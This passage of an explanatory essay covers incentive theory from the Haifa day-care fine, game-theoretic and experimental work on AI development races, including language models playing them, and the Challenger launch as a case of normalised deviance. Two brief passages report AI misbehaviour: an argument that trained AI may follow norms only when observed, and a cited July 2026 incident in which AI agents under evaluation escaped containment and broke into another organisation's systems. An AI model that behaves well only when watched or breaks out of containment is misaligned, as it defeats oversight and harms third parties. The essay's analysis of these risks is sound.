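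"A Fine Is a Price" also offers an explanation in which parents are perfectly rational and selfish. A day-care owner may be severe, and able to expel a child, or mild, and able only to charge a fine. The parents don't know which kind the owner is, so they limit their lateness to avoid provoking a severe one. When the owner introduces a fine, they conclude that she is mild and that nothing worse will happen. They still know this after the fine ends, so they keep coming late.

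This explanation fits the invented numbers equally well. Suppose the parent doesn't care about the norm but believes that being late carries a 2% chance of losing a place worth 1,000 to her. Her expected loss is 20, the same as her loss from breaking the norm in the earlier example. A fine that removes this fear has the same effect as a fine that removes the norm. We can't tell the two explanations apart from records of lateness, and Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could refute neither explanation.

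A different experiment might distinguish between these explanations. If the contract stated from the start that ten late pick-ups meant expulsion, a fine would tell parents nothing new about the worst that could happen. If fear of expulsion had kept them punctual, the fine should then reduce lateness. If the fine leads parents to see lateness as something they can buy rather than a favour from the staff, lateness could still rise. The French town kept the threat of exclusion and lateness fell, but the town also appealed to parents' consideration for the staff.

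In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose modelling people without utility. They treat a person as something like a language model. In their theory, people act by "predictive pattern completion", continuing the present situation as their experience and culture have taught them to, much as a language model continues a text. A norm, in this theory, is behaviour encouraged by a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval.

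*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival to rational choice theory. In it, a person decides what to do by answering a question worded after March and Olsen's work: "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" One could use the theory to argue that the notice in Haifa made collecting a child resemble paying for a service, and that parents did what people usually do when they pay. This explanation doesn't require the parents to put a number on the teacher's disapproval.

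Leibo and colleagues argue that learned patterns can also explain how incentives affect people, and that rational-choice models depend too much on payoffs the modeller has to supply. The invented parent illustrates this second objection. She comes on time if the norm has a weight of 20, but late even without a fine if its weight is 14, and the formula doesn't determine which weight is right. Their theory also allows people's tastes to develop through experience, whereas a rational-choice model usually takes them as given.

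They conclude that if both theories explain the same facts, the simpler one should be preferred, and that theirs is simpler because it has no reward term. This is debatable, because the theory replaces the reward term with a large trained network, which can have billions of adjustable numbers. Theories that explain the same past results can also differ in how well they predict new ones.

### Predicting in advance

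It is hard to say what pattern completion would have predicted in Haifa without specifying which patterns the parents had learned. A parent who read the notice might become more careful if she had learned that fines are for wrongdoing, or relax if she had learned that extra services cost money.

Leibo and colleagues could make their account more definite by using a language model in place of the parents. They would describe a new fine to the model and publish its answer before the trial. The Haifa experiment would be a poor test because it is famous and its result is probably in the model's training data.

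The logic of appropriateness has a similar problem. Newark and Becker (2021) observe in *Bringing the Logic of Appropriateness into the Lab* that research on it had mostly clarified the concept and explained behaviour after the fact. Gneezy and Rustichini's account of norms is an example of such after-the-fact explanation. To explain why lateness stayed high, they had to add a rule that something once sold remains a commodity. They admitted that using three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal".

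Newark and Becker ran an experiment in which 710 people played four games about money and fairness, deciding by either the logic of appropriateness or the logic of consequences. Those using the logic of appropriateness rejected more unfair offers in one game and repaid trust more generously in another. Otherwise the two groups did not differ significantly. This similarity fits Goldmann's (2005) complaint in *Appropriateness and consequences* that the two logics overlap a great deal. March and Olsen (2005) themselves grant in *Elaborating the "New Institutionalism"* that a committed believer in one perspective can treat its rivals as a "special case".

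Krupka and Weber have the best record of prediction here, because they measured the norm in one group and tested their predictions on another. Their success comes more from the measurement than from the utility function. The ratings record what people consider appropriate, so March and Olsen or Leibo and colleagues could use them too. But the utility function adds an exchange rate between money and appropriateness, which a modeller can use to estimate how large a fine must be to work without the norm. A modeller couldn't get that estimate from a description of roles.

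### Fines for AI companies

A government that fines AI companies for breaking safety rules needs such an estimate. Suppose a company would gain $15 million by releasing a model before completing a required safety test. If the fine is $10 million and the company treats it as a price, it will pay and release early. The Haifa teachers saw every late parent, but a regulator may miss violations. If it detects one in five, a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $2 million, and the fine would have to exceed $75 million to make early release unprofitable. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that an AI system trained on scored behaviour may likewise learn a norm as a price that applies only if someone notices.

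A large enough fine should deter companies whichever explanation of the Haifa result is right, but the explanations have different implications for small fines. In the deterrence model, a small fine does a little good or none. If it displaces a norm, it can do harm, because managers who thought that a responsible company finishes its tests may come to see skipping them as a business expense. It can also do harm by revealing that the regulator has no stronger penalty.

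Companies may respond differently from parents. They employ people to compare costs and benefits, which favours the deterrence model, and a fine can't displace a norm that a company never followed. But the engineers and managers who run the tests may have their own professional norms, and the company pays the fine, not them. The studies of parents, drivers and survey respondents can't settle this because none of them included companies' decisions. A better test would follow companies before and after a regulator first fines something they had mostly avoided voluntarily, and compare them with similar companies outside its jurisdiction.

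Until such evidence exists, the French scheme is a safer example for regulators to follow than the one in Haifa. A regulator could scale fines to a company's revenue and the length of the violation, explain what harm the rule prevents, and keep a stronger penalty in reserve, such as suspending sales of the model. It should also be wary of introducing a small fine as an experiment, because lateness in Haifa was still high when the researchers stopped counting, four weeks after the fine ended.

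## Companies racing to build AI: game theory against a laboratory experiment

A fine changes what a company gains by releasing a model before testing it, but that gain also depends on what its rivals do. The engineer and her colleague, who were competing for one launch date, both rushed because each did better by rushing whatever the other did. AI governance researchers use games like this to study when companies or countries competing to build advanced AI will neglect safety. In July 2026, two of these researchers reported an experiment in which people played such a game for money.

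### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

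Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. In the Nash equilibrium, these effects balance. With n teams, each chooses:

s = μ / (e × n), or full safety if this comes to more than 1

If μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams will both choose full safety. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. The safety level s falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 20%.

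Information also makes the race more dangerous. With the same μ and e, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. Contrary to the general pattern, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own if capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

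Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging projects and building trust would usually help. They also suggest that teams should sometimes keep their progress secret, though they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### When unsafe play spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the single choice of a safety level with many rounds. In each round two companies share a market worth b = 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe company has a speed of 1 and pays a cost of c = 1 for its precautions. An unsafe one has a speed of 1.5 and pays nothing. If nobody detects unsafe work, a company earns the following in each round:

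| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

The first company to finish also wins a large prize, and companies that finish together split it. A company loses everything with probability p if it has always been unsafe, and with probability p/2 if it has been unsafe half the time.

Han and colleagues don't assume that companies work out an equilibrium. They simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. In a short race the prize matters far more than the rounds, and two comparisons determine the result, where v is the speed of an unsafe company:

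- Two unsafe companies split the prize just as two safe ones do, but v times sooner, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Both do better being safe if v × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p > 1 − 1/v.
- Against a safe rival, an unsafe company wins the whole prize, and against an unsafe one it wins half. A safe company wins half and nothing. If both kinds of rival are equally common, unsafe play earns more when 1.5 × v × (1 − p) is greater than 0.5, which means p < 1 − 1/(3v).

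At a speed of 1.5, unsafe play therefore spreads whenever the risk is below 78%, but above 33% companies would be better off if all were safe. Han and colleagues recommend regulation between these two limits. Above 78% companies choose safety anyway, and below 33% regulation would make them worse off. With more than two teams, unsafe play spreads at higher risks too, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe, and that team then wins. In a very long race, companies can instead be more cautious than is good for them.

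The recommendation not to regulate below 33% needs care because "better off" refers to the racing companies' average payoff, which excludes harm to the public. The 33% limit also depends on counting earnings per round, which rewards both companies for finishing sooner. If only the size of the prize mattered, two companies would do better being safe at any risk above zero.

These results assume that every company competes equally with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest. Unsafe play became much less common, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole population through a well-connected minority.

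### Playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5, and earned the amount in the table above. After each round, they saw each other's move, position and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

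A player's risk of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race.

In a nine-round race, a player's expected earnings would be:

| Rival | Player's Unsafe rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
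|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe | 1 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Safe | 2 | 109.3 | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 8 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 9 | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Against a rival who always plays Safe, the first Unsafe round turns a tie into a win. With a 60% maximum, it adds 50 from the prize and 1.4 from the round itself. It also creates a 6.7% risk of losing about 110, an average loss of 7.4, so the net gain is 44. A second Unsafe round adds only another 1.4 and its risk reduces the expected payoff by about 7.5, so the best plan is to play Unsafe exactly once.

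Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, the maximum risk matters more. If it is 60%, matching the rival in every round is worth 27.2, more than staying behind. If it is 90%, matching is worth only 6.8, so it is better to stay half a step behind and earn 16.6 with no risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can win almost without risk by playing Unsafe once. With a maximum of 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies are always Unsafe and the copier that opens with Unsafe. At 90% the only one is the copier that opens with Safe, and two such players never play Unsafe. An evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread as in Han and colleagues' simulations, predicts the same switch. Pham,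 Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give its predictions at the main settings, which differ greatly from what people did:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

### What held up

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often with a 90% maximum risk than with 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their play. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

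The group with a 10% maximum played Unsafe more often, and the difference was statistically significant. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results. They also ran the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. People may well take more risks when the risk is low, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

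The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In a regression with no interactions between the predictors, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played it. That would raise a 45% chance of playing Unsafe to 66%. The effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a regression that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into mostly safe or mostly unsafe races.

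People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this was a weaker predictor and only marginally significant after controlling for the opponent's moves and the state of the race.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is even weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimate without interactions was that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

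Winners also played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points according to Pham and colleagues. The rules guarantee such a difference, so it isn't evidence against the title. Both players take the same number of turns and only Unsafe moves earn extra steps, so the winner is always the one who played Unsafe more often. The same rule makes the effect of falling behind hard to measure, because the players in the lead have already chosen Unsafe more, and many of them will keep doing so out of habit or preference. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from these tendencies by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

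### Companies below their targets

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people played Unsafe because they feared falling behind. The behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963, offers a similar explanation. In it, managers compare results with a target, much as Simon's house seller compares offers with an acceptable price. When results fall short, managers look for a remedy and accept more risk. Similarly, in prospect theory, people below their reference point tend to gamble to get back to it. In a race, the rival's position is a natural target.

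The opposite prediction is also plausible, because managers who see poor results as a threat to the company's survival may become rigid and cautious. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) found six earlier studies in which performance affected risk-taking by companies below their targets. Four pointed to more risk and two to less. They then studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky decision. When results fell further below the company's own past level, small shipbuilders expanded less, while large ones either expanded more or did not change, depending on the measure. Audia and Greve argue that a large company can survive a failed expansion, so its managers concentrate on the target, while managers of a small one concentrate on avoiding bankruptcy.

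They also measured performance against other shipbuilders, a comparison closer to a race, and found no significant effect. Greve had earlier found strong effects of this kind among radio stations, which resemble each other more than shipyards do. AI companies that build similar models and publish scores on the same tests are probably more like radio stations in this respect.

The average effects across the field are small. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, a meta-analysis of 156 studies, reports average effect sizes between −0.106 and 0.055, depending on the context and what the studies measured.

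Studies of airlines deal specifically with safety, unlike the evidence above. Gaba and Greve's *Safe or Profitable* (2019) found that less profitable airlines changed their fleets more in response to accidents. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident that destroyed an aircraft, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Gaba and Greve argue that managers under pressure give priority to whichever goal matters more for survival, and an airline might not survive another crash. Peter Madsen's study of large US airlines from 1990 to 2007, summarised in Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), found that accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets and less frequent when they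 were far below or far above them.

An AI company that has fallen behind might cut its safety testing to catch up, or it might become more careful because it could not survive a scandal. Which is more likely depends on its reserves and on whether its managers think an accident would ruin the company. The experiment isn't evidence either way, because its players had no company to lose.

### How much game theory can explain

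Tit for tat, or copying the opponent's last move, is a standard strategy in game theory, and people often use it in repeated games. The records of moves fit both a player who copies out of annoyance and one who has worked out that answering Unsafe with Unsafe discourages the opponent from playing it.

Calculation could also explain why players who are behind choose Unsafe. A player who is sure to lose earns more in every round by playing Unsafe and risks nothing, because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. In a version where losers could suffer one too, a maximiser with no hope of winning would have much less reason to play Unsafe. If people who were behind still played it just as much, that would support the behavioural explanation.

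Fernández Domingos and Han's own evolutionary model reproduces the broad pattern of results, with more Unsafe play at 10% and similar levels at 60% and 90%. This is limited support for the model, because they designed its four strategies after seeing how people played, and it fit best when players' strategies depended only weakly on earnings. If players chose among the four strategies at random, half of all moves would be Unsafe, which is close to the observed 56% to 64%. A model with this much randomness can describe the results, but the version with less randomness, which makes a more definite prediction, was wrong about the 90% group.

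That failure counts against the model as a description of people playing for a £2 prize after reading four pages of instructions. A company board has far more at stake, months to decide and staff to do the calculations. It might come closer to the equilibrium, or its members might be less sensitive to risk because they would not bear the losses personally. The model treats each company as a single player, so it can't represent what happens inside a company.

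### Language models as players

Language models are a cheap substitute for people in such experiments. In August 2026 Pham and colleagues reported how seven models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. The researchers compared the first five rounds with 340 of the human records.

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
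| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano played quite differently from people, although it would seem the best substitute for them. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next move, the opponent's last move had 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. It had 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, about the same as for people, but Sonnet played Unsafe less than half as often as they did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is closer to the equilibrium prediction than to how people played.

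People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues grouped the records into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people. All of Claude Opus 5's races, and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's, fell into just two. A researcher could mix several models to imitate the human variety, but would need human data to get the proportions right, and having that data would make the models largely unnecessary.

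Describing a company's executive to the models as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human data, attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A researcher who gives simulated executives different attitudes to risk could therefore conclude from the simulation that these attitudes drive the race.

A model may also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. The stronger models may do much better, so this result is mainly a reason to test a model's understanding before interpreting its moves.

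In races with three to five players, neither of the two models tested became steadily less safe as the number of players grew. This doesn't refute Armstrong and colleagues' result about extra teams, because the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

If a company let a language model make decisions in the company's development race, these findings would be direct evidence about a player, though only for that model and those instructions. They are very weak evidence about human executives, because a researcher could choose a model to support almost any conclusion about how often people cut corners.

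### What a regulator could take from this

If companies respond to expected payoffs, the regulator should lower the expected payoff of unsafe development through fines, liability or a greater chance of detection. The model implies that behaviour switches at a threshold, so a modest increase in penalties may have no effect while a slightly larger one may change behaviour sharply. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. But it doesn't show that penalties fail in general, because only winners could suffer a setback and the stakes were tiny.

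If companies mainly copy each other, it is more important to prevent the first unsafe move, or to stop others from copying it. Rivals could agree on common tests and let inspectors check that everyone runs them. This recommendation fits both the behavioural account and tit for tat, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between them. But openness also creates risks, because players who can see unsafe moves can copy them, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. An inspector could reduce both problems by reporting whether a company has completed its tests without revealing how advanced its model is.

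If falling behind makes companies reckless, the regulator should watch those that have just lost the lead, or make second place more rewarding, for example through profit-sharing agreements. The shipbuilding results suggest that, among companies that have lost ground, large ones need closer watching than small ones. This is the least well supported of the three approaches, because the effect of race position was fragile and companies differ so much.

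Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure rather than concentrating on individual risk. But they acknowledge that every participant faced the same competition, so their experiment could not show whether reducing it would make people act more safely. Varying the size of the prize, or giving the loser a share of it, would test this with few other changes to the design.

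## The Challenger launch and AI companies: one decision-maker or many routines

The race models treat each company as a single player with one set of beliefs and preferences, but real companies decide through boards, managers, engineers and contractors. The decision by NASA, the American space agency, to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 has one of the fullest public records of any decision of this kind. A joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

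### A fault that became normal

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty was meant to keep hot gas away from them. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, reconstructed how the two organisations responded when gas did reach the rings.

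| Date | What engineers found | What Thiokol and NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure opened the joint instead of closing it | Kept the basic design, although a Marshall engineer called this "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | Did not discuss it in the safety review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
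| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted the damage, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and flew again |
| June 1985 | A first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had damaged the second | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |

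In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) calls this process the normalisation of deviance. After a flight, engineers found a sign of danger and officially acknowledged it. They reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, although the original design allowed for none. Each decision seemed routine, and the people involved didn't notice how far the standard had moved.

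The pattern of damage made this easier. Several clean flights often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. The cold in January 1985 looked like a freak event. When damage began to appear on every flight in mid-1985, its regularity reassured engineers that they understood it.

Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. The engineers who protested on the eve of the launch had for years recommended flying with damaged seals. She also found that managers had followed every rule for launch decisions, but the Presidential Commission found that they broke at least one. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to the next level of management, although NASA's procedures required it to.

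### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. They feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

Most of the main participants testified before the Presidential Commission. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off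 his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then reversed the recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

Lund changed his answer within about half an hour, with almost no new evidence. That is hard to explain if he had one fixed utility function and one estimate of the risk. It fits March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness better, because a colleague had reminded him of a different role. But Lund also testified that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, and a rational person may well become less sure when an expert disagrees.

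His main explanation was that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff were trying to prove that the seal would fail, and they couldn't. An expected utility maximiser needs no such proof. If a delay loses 1 unit of utility and a disaster loses 1,000 (invented numbers), waiting is better when it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

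### Three ways to explain a government's decision

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out three models of how governments decide and applied each of them to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. They can also be applied to the Challenger launch:

- In the rational policy model, the government is a single decision-maker that picks the best option for its goals. NASA weighed the cost of delay against the risk and launched.
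- In the organisational process model, what a government does is largely the output of organisations following their routines. NASA's launch rules set no limit for the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy saw no violation that he had to report to the officials above him.
- In the bureaucratic politics model, decisions come out of bargaining between people with different interests and power. Thiokol's managers were dealing with an important customer, and Boisjoly had warned six months earlier that NASA might give the contract to a competitor.

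The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis fails to explain it and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. An analyst can nearly always find one of Allison's three models that fits a decision already made, so a test of the models has to start from what each one rules out.

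Modelling NASA and its contractors as a single decision-maker excludes, among other things, their differing estimates of risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

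Modelling an organisation as a single decision-maker also assumes that it acts on everything its members know. But the two most senior officials in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, didn't know about the argument with Thiokol. The director of Marshall heard only that someone had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

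In Cyert and March's behavioural theory of the firm, managers often deal with conflicting targets one at a time, and standard procedures settle most decisions. When managers miss a target, their search for a remedy is local, meaning that it stays close to the problem and to what they already do.

The history of the seals includes a case of local search. Before each flight, workers pumped air between the rings to check that they were sealing. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air in even if a ring was faulty, so NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and hot gas then reached the rings through them. As the test pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the joints around the nozzle rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted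 the test to work.

### What 24 successful flights could prove

Some of the growing confidence at NASA was rational. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much a run of successes should reassure someone who starts with no idea of the risk, so that every possible chance of failure seems equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the estimated chance of failure next time is:

1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of losing a shuttle on the next flight is 1 in 2 before the first flight and 1 in 26 after 24 successful flights. NASA's management put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, which under the same rule would require 99,998 flights without a failure.

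Laplace's rule is too pessimistic here, because NASA knew a lot about rockets before the first shuttle flew. According to Feynman, 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, and he thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs. Suppose NASA had treated that rate as equivalent to a record of one failure in 50 rockets. The 24 flights, with two boosters each, add 48 successes, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 98 for each booster, or about 1 in 49 for each flight. NASA's working engineers put the overall risk at roughly 1 in 100.

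The flights couldn't show that management's figure was better than the engineers'. A run of 24 successes has a 79% chance if the risk is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost a 100% chance if it is 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should, after those flights, give management's a probability of only 56%.

This calculation counts each flight only as a success, but the damage to the rings was evidence too. Managers had argued that the rings had a safety factor of three, because gas had eroded them only a third as deeply as it took to make one fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

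The record also linked ring damage to cold. On the night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which gas had damaged the rings, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be less than half a percent. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

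Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure government funds, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

The second reason is close to what Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls structural secrecy. Senior officials depend on project teams for their information, which loses detail as it moves up even if nobody hides anything. After the cold flight of January 1985, for instance, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of low temperature. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that did not mention temperature.

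### Managers who don't bear the cost of failure

Feynman's first reason suggests a stronger utility-based model, the principal–agent model. In this model, a principal leaves a decision to an agent who has different interests and often knows more. Here the principal could be the public, and the agent could be a manager who approves launches.

Suppose again that a delay costs 1 in total and a lost shuttle costs 1,000. The manager bears half the cost of a delay, through missed targets and awkward questions from superiors, but only 1% of the cost of a disaster, because most of it falls on the astronauts and the public. If p is the chance of disaster that a delay would remove, then:

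- The public prefers to wait if p × 1,000 is greater than 1, which means p is above 0.1%.
- The manager prefers to wait if p × 10 is greater than 0.5, which means p is above 5%.

If p is 2%, the manager launches even though the public would rather wait. The manager knows the exact risk and reasons correctly, but has a motive to report a low figure and to keep the argument away from superiors. So the model can explain both the launch and the 1 in 100,000 figure without assuming that anyone came to see damage as normal.

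Vaughan argues against this kind of explanation. NASA's managers had cancelled launches before, and they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was between 40°F and 50°F. A calculating manager who feared the cold would have done so, because a delay of a few hours would have done them little harm. However, the afternoon would still have been colder than the 53°F that Thiokol's engineers wanted. Her stronger evidence is that the engineers had approved the earlier flights. They had less to gain from keeping to the schedule than managers did, although their employer's contract was at stake.

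In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. NASA had seen foam damage for years and had come to accept it, as it had with the O-ring damage. By then the managers responsible for the Challenger decision had moved or retired, so the cause can't simply have been their personal preferences. The repetition fits Vaughan's account, but it also fits the principal–agent model, because NASA was still under pressure to keep to a schedule.

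The two explanations call for different remedies. If the manager's share of the cost of a disaster rises from 1% to 10%, the risk above which the manager prefers to wait falls from 5% to 0.5%. A manager who knows that the risk is 2% will then wait, but one who sincerely believes that it is 1 in 100,000 will still launch, and only a better estimate of the risk would help.

### Are AI companies drifting too?

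In September 2026 Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, applied Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They studied Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. From these cases and earlier research they took four mechanisms, which they also see in AI development:

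- Production pressure: competition between companies and between countries makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- False assurance from past success: each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and leaders work separately, so warnings may not reach or influence those who decide.
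- Erosion of independent oversight: AI companies write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

Their evidence about AI companies comes from published research, company policies and the statements of people who left. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another organisation's systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that OpenAI had gradually come to accept such failures.

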